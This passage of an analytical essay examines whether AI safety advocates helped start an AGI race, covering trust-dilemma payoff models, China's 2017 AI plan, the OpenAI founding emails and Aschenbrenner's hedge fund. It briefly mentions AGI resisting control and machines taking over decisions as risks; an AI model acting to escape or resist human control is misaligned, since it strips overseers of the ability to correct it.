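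If these dangers are serious enough, the race becomes what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

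*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches a similar conclusion but questions more of the case for racing. According to the paper, that case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that match these assumptions and then revise those payoffs in steps, stressing that only their ranking matters.

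| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Even if AGI doesn't resist control, people could use it to seize power, or competition could push them to hand over more and more decisions to machines. Technical safety research alone can't prevent these outcomes, and there is a limit to how fast laws and institutions can adapt.

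Supporters of racing sometimes reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI development would also slow their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. That seems right unless the number of safety researchers and their computing power grow to compensate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would more likely shrink the share of researchers and computing power that goes to safety.

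They think AI may improve gradually, so they doubt that a lead would be decisive. The leader might have to be many generations ahead to dominate, and a rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. If so, finishing second would also be less terrible. The table still gives holding back alone a payoff of 0, so it somewhat understates their case.

The higher payoff for cooperation reflects benefits such as joint safety research and enforceable rules, and it turns the payoff table into a trust dilemma. Without this increase, racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint, so a state loses nothing by racing.

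### If the rival races anyway

In every row of the table, racing is better than holding back if the rival is going to race. People who favour racing, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness* (2024), base their best reply on this. They can accept that a race is dangerous and that mutual restraint would be better, and still argue that mutual restraint isn't possible because nobody can trust China to keep to it. As Roussel and colleagues report, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

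Katzke and Futerman's payoffs make the reply look weaker than it is. A state gets 0 if it holds back alone and 1 if both sides race, so being left behind is only slightly worse than racing. But the argument's premise is that the loser ends up at the winner's mercy. If being left behind is worth −50 and the other numbers stay the same, a state should hold back only if it is at least 86 percent sure that its rival will too. Inspections would have to be very good to give it that confidence.

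But if a mutual race is also worth −50, because it would probably end in war or loss of control, a state should hold back whenever there is any chance that its rival will too. The disagreement therefore depends on whether losing to a rival would be much worse than a race that both enter. Someone who fears Chinese domination far more than uncontrolled AI will tend to think it would be, and will want to race even after accepting most of *The Manhattan Trap*.

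*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a bleaker reason to expect a race. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe would be, because it hurts everybody and so cancels out when a player compares racing with waiting. But the harm cancels out only if it is the same whether the player races or waits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a competitor that takes fewer precautions makes a disaster more likely, so its choice affects the risk. A state's choice also affects the risk in Roussel and colleagues' model, where, as described earlier, states pause if the harm would be large enough.

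The model identifies a different obstacle, called Subversion. The leader is confident enough of winning to pause for safety, but the laggard sees the pause as its only chance to catch up. In the winner-takes-all case with little technological uncertainty, suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both were equally careful. By the model's formulas, the leader should pause even against a racing rival once the harm from catastrophe is about as large as the benefit of a safe win. The laggard should keep racing until the harm is about 3.7 times the benefit. Between those values, trust can't help, because the laggard would race even if it were sure the leader had stopped.

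Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on what a state should do if one were. They also argue that a state can influence what its rival does. Starting to race makes the rival more likely to race, while holding back leaves time to negotiate. A state could also threaten to sabotage a rival's project, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that such threats could escalate into war.

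Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would be verifiable because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that verification could become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

Their argument also depends on states being well informed, which the attention hazard puts in doubt. A government that has learned only that AGI is powerful will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. Its rival may fully understand the dangers, but in a trust dilemma it has reason to race once it sees that the first government won't hold back.

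## Whether states and investors would have noticed without advocates

A government could come to see AGI as strategically decisive without hearing any warnings, because it can watch AI improve and see its rivals spend money on it. If governments would have reached this view anyway, the people who warned about AGI did less to start a race than the attention hazard argument implies.

Without them, the outcome could have differed in three ways:

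- whether governments and investors ever recognized AGI's importance
- when they recognized it
- under what description they recognized it, such as an important industry, a military tool, or a prize that lets its holder dominate everyone else

People who say that governments would have noticed AGI anyway usually mean that they would have noticed eventually. This is probably right, since a machine able to do most intellectual work could hardly stay unnoticed for good. But advocates may still have led governments to notice sooner, or supplied the description of AGI that governments adopted. The description matters because a government that sees AGI as a decisive prize has more reason to hurry than one that sees AI as an ordinary industry.

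The think tank RAND ran exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. But participants brought their own definitions of AGI, so the more hawkish ones may have preferred a definition that supported their views.

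### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the world's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* calls the 2016 match a "Sputnik moment" for China, where it drew more attention than in the United States. The investor Kai-Fu Lee uses the same phrase for the 2017 match. Two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the Go defeats had influenced the plan, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*.

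AlphaGo's matches probably made an existing Chinese AI effort larger and more urgent. China's response looks like recognition without advocates, because it followed a board game rather than a warning, but its interest in AI predated the matches. A three-year AI plan from May 2016, which the Georgetown think tank CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, carried out a State Council campaign that had begun in 2015. Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily before the state set any targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

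The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes AI as a "strategic technology", a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth. It sets targets for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with the core AI industry growing from 150 billion to 1 trillion yuan between those years. It calls for the use of AI in hospitals, courts, factories and the armed forces, and lists unemployment and violations of privacy among the dangers. One of its many research topics is combined human and machine intelligence that could match or exceed human levels. But it treats AI as urgent because countries benefit from leading in such a broad technology, and it does not suggest that the first country past some threshold would dominate the others.

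Another part of the plan's justification was that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy. The plan then alarmed Washington. Governments can alarm each other in this way without help from advocates.

China's official description has changed little since. In April 2025, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts, Xi Jinping again called AI "a strategic technology".

### Putin's remark and the American commission

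The Associated Press reported on a talk Vladimir Putin gave to students in September 2017 under the headline *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017). This remark comes much closer to describing a decisive prize than anything in the Chinese plan's case for urgency, although Putin was speaking of AI in general. It is weak evidence about Russian policy because he was speaking in a televised lesson for the start of the school year, and the Kremlin's transcript of the opening remarks, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), is largely a pep talk about careers and national achievement. Russia adopted a national AI strategy only two years later, in a decree that CSET translated as *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019).

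It is also unclear whether Putin reached the idea independently. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned about advanced AI by then, and Putin himself mentioned threats that were hard to predict. But his remark does show that the idea "whoever leads in AI rules the world" can be stated in one sentence, without any technical theory.

Early talk in Washington was about China and ordinary AI. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) described a conference of Pentagon officials and technology executives at which everyone talked about China. One policy analyst complained that the government was saying the right things but doing "not a hell of a lot".

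The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, hosted that conference. Its *Final Report*, published in 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It recommended raising non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. It mentioned "significant first-mover advantages" but denied that AI was a single breakthrough or that the competition resembled the race to the moon.

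A draft from January 2021 explains where the commission expected those advantages to come from. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and attracts still more users, until a few platforms dominate. If those platforms were Chinese, China could gather the world's data and pressure other countries. This winner-takes-most argument would apply just as well to a search engine.

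In the same draft, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy and on security, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". It said the United States should still work towards more general AI as a long-term goal. So the commission could treat AI as a contest for national power while giving AGI little weight.

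Advocates at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2020) sent the commission a joint comment, and one of the commissioners, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Contact with people who took AGI seriously was evidently not enough for the commission to make AGI central.

A blunter appeal also failed in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later decided this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI did not get the money, although the officials had heard nearly the full case for AGI as a strategic prize.

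### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let anyone with an internet connection judge a fairly general AI system for themselves. Investors could see that people wanted the product, so they didn't have to believe in a decisive strategic advantage, or even in AGI, to invest in OpenAI.

Before 2022, investment depended more on belief in AI's importance. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 with few staff and no public product. In a discussion that year, the researcher Ozzie Gooen thought most of the money had come from people close to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Eric Schmidt also invested. Some commercial investors were involved in AI by then too. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and has now put in $13 billion. Still, it seems likely that advocates affected the timing of investment more before 2022 than after.

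ChatGPT alone can't explain why the idea of a decisive strategic advantage spread in Washington after its release. Officials could learn from the chatbot that machines now write competent prose, but they needed an argument to conclude that whoever builds its distant successor will dominate the world. People who worried about AI had been making that argument for years.

If safety writing helped inspire OpenAI's founders, ChatGPT is also not clear evidence that states and investors would have noticed AGI's importance without advocates. The same may be true of AlphaGo, since safety writing may have helped inspire DeepMind's founders too.

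In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones and seemed to use far less computing power. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared how officials and the public in the United States and China talked about the release. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". American officials concluded that the export controls on chips were leaking, while Chinese state media concluded that they had failed. On Reddit, the chips came up mainly in connection with Nvidia's share price.

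These reactions were about national standing, chips and money, and none of them required a view about AGI. Some people also used R1's release to support what they already thought. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, so the model is very unlikely to have prompted the decision, but Trump's adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that the decision was right.

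Liu and Widder describe a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as evidence of a race. Once started, such a loop can continue without further warnings, and it makes the original cause harder to identify.

### What advocates may have supplied

Governments long ignored companies that openly said they were building AGI, which is the best evidence that attention wasn't automatic. Gooen (2021), in *Why don't governments seem to mind*, pointed out that a company claiming to build a private nuclear arsenal would draw attention at once, while companies claiming to build AGI got "crickets". The arguments for AGI's strategic importance were easy to find, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes how a single project could come to dominate the world, had been a bestseller in 2014.

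Readers offered several explanations for governments' public silence. Officials might have taken the companies' claims for marketing, as they did with plans to colonize Mars. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, expected governments to pay more attention as powerful AI came closer, as they had with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. David Manheim thought governments struggled with anything more than a few years away, and said an agency such as the Pentagon could not publicly respond to a domestic company even if it was concerned. Some officials may therefore have been interested without saying so publicly.

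Belfield's prediction has held up well, but it is mostly about when governments would notice AGI and leaves open how they would interpret it.

A small group of writers introduced the idea of a winner-takes-all threshold, and little has still been written about it. As late as August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS wrote that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had received "less rigorous attention" than the technology itself. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

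Many of those actors were technology companies, which had their own reasons to talk about China. Zuckerberg's testimony suggests that they would have talked about a race even if nobody had written about AGI, though probably a race for market share and weapons. As AI became more capable, somebody in a defence ministry would surely have compared it to the atomic bomb, so advocates can't be the only possible source of the idea that AGI is decisive. They seem to have supplied a developed version of that idea, with a vocabulary and a reason to expect the lead to be permanent, when officials began looking for one.

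Chinese officials have seen the same AI products as American officials, yet China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. So seeing impressive AI does not by itself make a government believe that AI offers a decisive advantage. The comparison is imperfect because China has fewer advanced chips, which gives it a practical reason to say that applications matter most.

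### How much earlier would matter

If advocates only led states and investors to recognize AGI's strategic importance sooner than they otherwise would have, the harm depends on how much sooner AGI arrives as a result, which can vary widely.

In one version, developers buy 1 unit in the first year and double their purchases every year, because each year's results attract more investors. Their total passes 1,000 units in the tenth year. A warning that starts the process two years sooner brings AGI forward by two years.

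In the other version, spending stays flat, but chips double in performance every year whatever AI developers do. The total again passes 1,000 in the tenth year. Starting two years sooner adds less than one unit because the early chips are slow, so AGI arrives in the same year as it would have without the early start.

Video game sales paid for much of the early progress in graphics chips, which would have happened without any interest in AI, but AI companies now finance a great deal of chip development. A few months of extra attention in 2015 may therefore have changed little, unless it led someone to start a company or research programme that kept growing. Even a short delay could be valuable later on, for instance if it gave two governments time to finish negotiating an agreement.

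Several kinds of evidence could date when attention arrived, though they are not equally useful:

- **Strategy texts** are the most informative because they give reasons. After the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed, its team carried on, as AI Today (2025) relates, in what became the Special Competitive Studies Project. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) urged the president to win "the AGI competition" through "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Four years earlier, the commission had put general AI decades away.
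- **Budgets** show how much a government cares about AI but rarely why. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but that covers military AI of every kind.
- **Hearings** are useful only if one checks what people said in them. Senators and witnesses invoked Chinese competition in 2018 and again in 2025, so a count of hearings that mention it would not reveal when AGI became the concern.
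- **Investment rounds** date interest precisely, and comparing rounds before and after a jump in capability can suggest what investors responded to. But they don't separate investors who believed in AGI from those who expected a profitable software company.

Gooen's list of signs included detailed government reports on AGI and politicians discussing it in public. By that standard, the situation had clearly changed by November 2024. That month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported.

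That was ten years after *Superintelligence* and two years after ChatGPT. If the arguments alone had been enough, official interest should have come sooner. The dates fit better with the view that visible capability largely determined when American officials paid attention, and the existing arguments influenced how they interpreted it. This is only a reasonable guess, since there is just one history to examine. Advocates may also have affected the timing indirectly, by encouraging the people who built the systems that officials noticed.

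Attention did not immediately lead to state control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) observed that governments were still much less involved in developing AI than they had been with nuclear weapons or space exploration.

By 2026, AI's importance was already so visible that a warning could reveal little more about it. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) cited recent events to explain its commission's sense of urgency. Leading companies were releasing a new frontier model roughly every two weeks, and an American AI company had become the first to reach a value of $5 trillion. The US military had used AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and Anthropic's Mythos model was changing the security landscape. American companies were also visibly spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. An official who reads another essay about AGI's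 power has probably seen all this already, but may not yet have decided whether AGI is a prize to win or a danger even to whoever gets it first.

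## How AI safety ideas reached company founders and investors

DeepMind and OpenAI built the products that made governments notice AI. If their founders got some of their ideas from people warning about AGI, those warnings may have sped up AGI development before any official took an interest.

Three kinds of evidence can help trace this influence: founders and investors may use the same vocabulary as people who worry about AI, they may have met or worked with those people, or they may have written down their motives at the time. Statements written at the time are usually the best evidence because hindsight can't have altered them, but the writer may still have been trying to persuade someone.

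Shared vocabulary alone is weak evidence that people hold the same beliefs or influenced one another. In 2010, Ben Goertzel, who had helped popularize the term AGI, was an adviser to the Singularity Institute. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the institute in 2000, and it warned that AGI could destroy humanity. Goertzel shared the institute's vocabulary but rejected its central warning in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), and he was trying to build AGI himself. He had also written about whether fast progress would take an "AGI Manhattan Project". Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, but that doesn't show that he had read Goertzel or anyone at the institute, since the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for any large and urgent scientific effort.

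### DeepMind's first investor

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, knew the arguments about dangerous AI well. On Halloween 2009, he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at a London meeting of transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the talk's final slide, which presented a scenario for the early 2020s.

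The same year, Legg wrote about how to fund safe AGI. He had the impression that the Singularity Institute wanted a single, centrally coordinated project to produce a provably correct design, which he compared to betting on one horse. He preferred something like a venture capital company for AGI, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Legg had considered the warnings and concluded that more AGI projects should get money. This is evidence of what he thought others should fund at the time, but not of why he later started a company.

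There is also evidence of personal contact. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a Substack summary of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superintelligence, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced the two founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who put money into DeepMind.

The introduction was valuable because few investors in 2010 would consider a company that wanted to build AGI. Thiel was willing partly because the idea was unpopular, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, another account of Mallaby's book, on LessWrong. By late 2012, he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he stopped investing in it. Legg and Hassabis had already decided to build AGI and were in America looking for money, but Yudkowsky helped them find funding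 sooner than they might have otherwise. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared its assumption that AI would be safest if a single group built it.

The much larger sums that followed have a simpler explanation. The podcast episode *The Scouts* attributes Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind to a demonstration of the company's AI playing Atari games. Facebook offered more than Google, even though Hassabis thought after talking to Mark Zuckerberg that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. So at least one buyer was willing to outbid Google without seeing AGI as a unique prize. Elon Musk may also have influenced the sale by boasting to Google's Larry Page about his investment in DeepMind.

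Some people in the safety community worried about early investment in AGI at the time. In 2012, the AGI company Vicarious raised $15 million from Thiel's Founders Fund and from Good Ventures, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* imagined that the deal might lead investors to put $450 million into similar projects over ten years, and called this one of the worst cases. In this scenario, a third of the money would pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic research on AI's capabilities. The commenter thought it depended on venture capitalists realizing how much an AGI project could matter. In 2015, OpenAI alone announced $1 billion in commitments.

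### The emails that led to OpenAI

The best statement of motive with a known date is an email Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. It became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints it. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and believed the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be better "for someone other than Google to do it first".

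In the email, Altman moves from caution to competition in three sentences. Unlike the friend in Karnofsky's story, who never takes in the danger, he begins by asking whether AI could be stopped. He then gives up on that option and treats the danger as a reason to build.

In June, Altman proposed that the new laboratory aim to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest outcome. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would govern the technology. Altman was also preparing a letter about regulation, and Musk agreed both to the proposal and to Altman's suggestion that they wait to release the letter until the laboratory was under way.

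Musk's own emails are mostly about DeepMind. In November 2015, he told OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that they needed to announce much more than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The following February, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and his colleague Ilya Sutskever recalled that Musk feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". DeepMind had hoped to make AI safer by gathering the best researchers into one team, but Musk saw that plan as the threat.

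By then, both men had read about AI safety in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2015, Musk, Hassabis and Sutskever attended a meeting with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. That year DeepMind also invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board, held at Musk's company SpaceX, and described its plans to them. Musk and Hoffman then backed OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was angry because he thought they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

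Musk and Altman may have had other motives. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and, according to Mallaby, was still bitter a year after it turned him down. Altman wanted money from Musk, who was known to fear AI, so he had a reason to present the project to him as a response to danger. Both sides in the lawsuit also had reasons to choose emails that made them look good. The emails are strong evidence that fear of Google's lead was part of the case for OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it was either founder's real motive.

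Warnings also changed how OpenAI planned to work. In January 2016, a correspondent told Musk that publishing AI research openly might make the world more dangerous, and linked to an essay on the subject. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed, but they didn't discuss whether to continue trying to build it.

Business motives are easier to see in later documents. In an October 2022 email that Willison quotes, Altman told OpenAI's board that one plan would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. Mallaby says it hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. The release, which did much to draw Washington's attention to AI, therefore came partly from a race between two companies that both said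 they put safety first.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

By February 2023, Yudkowsky had spent more than two decades warning that AI could kill everyone. That month, Altman said publicly that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* recounts that Altman also called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky the same month, and in March Yudkowsky called in TIME for a complete halt to the development of powerful AI.

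The remark is valuable evidence because a founder was describing an influence on his own decision. But he made it more than seven years later, and he may have been teasing a critic. It also suited him to suggest that the most famous opponent of AGI had helped bring it about.

The evidence for the three claims differs. Mallaby's history supports the one about DeepMind's funding. The one about OpenAI rests mostly on Altman's word. The reason he gave Musk in May 2015 was that AI was coming and Google might build it first, an argument he may have learned from safety advocates or worked out himself. Nobody has counted the people who became interested in AGI, or asked how many would have found the subject anyway.

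### An AGI forecast becomes an investment fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner turned a forecast of AGI into an investment strategy. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than its supervisors, until OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he predicted AGI within a few years and urged the American government to take charge of building it. A few months later, he founded an investment firm of the same name. He says his first backers included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. By October 2025 the firm was a $1.5 billion hedge fund (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*).

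Aschenbrenner has been open about the connection between his essay and his fund. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." The essay had predicted that electricity shortages would hold back American AI more than chip shortages. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the fund's largest holding was Bloom Energy, a fuel cell maker, and that the fund had also invested in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

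Large American investment managers must report many of their holdings every quarter. The fund's reports give these totals:

| End of | Reported holdings |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | $0.26 billion |
| December 2025 | $5.52 billion |
| March 2026 | $13.68 billion |
| June 2026 | $20.35 billion |
| September 2026 | about $1.6 billion |

The March total comes from *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) and the June total from Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP*. The last figure is an estimate based on the 92 percent fall that Beren (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*.

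These totals are a poor measure of how much money the fund had. The reports leave out private companies and short sales (bets that a share's price will fall), and they count an option at the full value of the shares it covers. About $8.5 billion of the March total was options that would gain value if chip companies' shares fell. The fund's combined holdings of ordinary shares and bets on rising prices shrank slightly, from about $5.5 billion in December to $5.2 billion in March.

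The fund had also borrowed heavily. When its AI investments fell in July 2026, lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold a large part of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel. In August, Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had sent subpoenas to major banks about the fund's trading. The fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). These figures imply that it grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. About 70 percent of its portfolio is now in public shares and 30 percent in private companies.

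Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund would accept volatility but never "existential risk", by which he meant the risk of the fund collapsing. The phrase is a standard term among people who worry about human extinction.

Much of this money never reached an AI developer. Someone who buys existing shares in CoreWeave pays the previous owner, and helps CoreWeave only indirectly, by raising the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise new money. The fund may have mattered more by convincing other investors that AGI was a sensible bet. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Jane Street took a stake in the fund and lost money on it. But Jane Street had also invested early in Anthropic and CoreWeave, so it probably didn't need Aschenbrenner to convince it that AI was important.

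Aschenbrenner conveyed a particular version of the safety community's ideas. He thought that controlling superintelligence was a real but solvable problem, and that the methods researchers were already pursuing would probably work. An investor who accepted this would expect AGI to be both powerful and manageable, which is a good reason to invest.

### Does fear attract investment?

Other large investors speak of superintelligence as a prize without obviously drawing on the safety community. One is Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in April 2025, the largest any private technology company had raised at the time. Another is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

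Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that warnings help attract this money. He defines deep hype as promises of a transformed civilization too far in the future to check now. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but deep hype can continue because its deadline keeps moving. He argues that hopes and fears both make AGI seem urgent and inevitable, and that fear also makes its builders look like responsible guardians and lets them sell remedies. Altman, for instance, helped found Worldcoin, which offers an identity and payment system for a world full of AI.

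Karnofsky's story makes it plausible that a warning could attract investment even when it comes from someone like Yudkowsky, who wants AGI development to stop.

But Belsunces Gonçalves studied what AGI's promoters said and wrote, without testing why investors put in money. Investors may simply be responding to what AI can do and how much it might earn. He grants that talk of AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI. He also cites reports that Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI, for their agreement, as AI that generates at least $100 billion in profit, which is how investors would define it if they cared mainly about revenue.

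Some of the promises can be checked. In his essay, Aschenbrenner cited a top score of about 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and predicted that AI would master the test within a generation or two of models. By May 2026, one model had scored 94.3 percent. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, while most of his political proposals had made no progress. An investor could have followed his advice because his forecasts about technology were usually right.

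Revenue can't explain the earliest investments, since DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015 had nothing to sell. OpenAI's emails suggest that talk of danger may have attracted staff more than investors at the time. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to recruit the best people. OpenAI paid its founding researchers about $275,000 a year plus some stock, and one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he told Musk that the staff weren't worried, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

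## The national-security case for AGI after 2023, and its critics

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several people who expected AGI soon began writing for national-security officials. Besides warning the officials, they recommended strategies and explained them in terms of rivals, leads and deterrence. Such arguments can strengthen or weaken the beliefs that largely determine how a government responds to AGI: that AGI would be decisive, that its builder could control it, and that a rival is close behind.

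### A lead as a condition of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecasts that AI will be able to do any remote job by about 2027 if computing power and spending keep growing, and algorithms keep improving, at recent rates. Such AI could also do AI research, so superintelligence would follow about a year later, according to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to speed up every field of science and technology, and so give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage". In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he said the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives".

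Aschenbrenner thought that developers could most easily lose control during the rapid jump to superintelligence, and that a country well ahead of its rivals could take its time then. But he thought China could compete, and that American companies were handing it the key secrets of AGI "on a silver platter". If a rival stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the lead would disappear and American safety work would become mostly irrelevant. He predicted that the US government would start taking AGI seriously around 2027, and he considered a government AGI project inevitable. He wanted the project to have a sane chain of command, democratic partners, and rules to stop AGI from spreading.

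The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the idea that a lead allows more caution, but it also predicts that a leader takes fewer precautions as enmity grows. If enmity doubles, the leader needs twice the lead to be as careful as before. An essay that convinces both governments that the loser will be at the winner's mercy raises enmity. Aschenbrenner's essay could therefore make a race safer if the government followed his advice on security, but more dangerous if the essay mainly increased the fear of losing.

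Anthropic has made a similar case, with more emphasis on chips. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the former White House official Matt Pottinger predicted that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history" and urged the incoming administration to establish a historic advantage. After DeepSeek's releases in January 2025, Amodei called export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" (quoted in ChinaTalk). Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee that America must win the AI race, but that winning was not enough without dealing with AI's risks. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could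 let China catch up.

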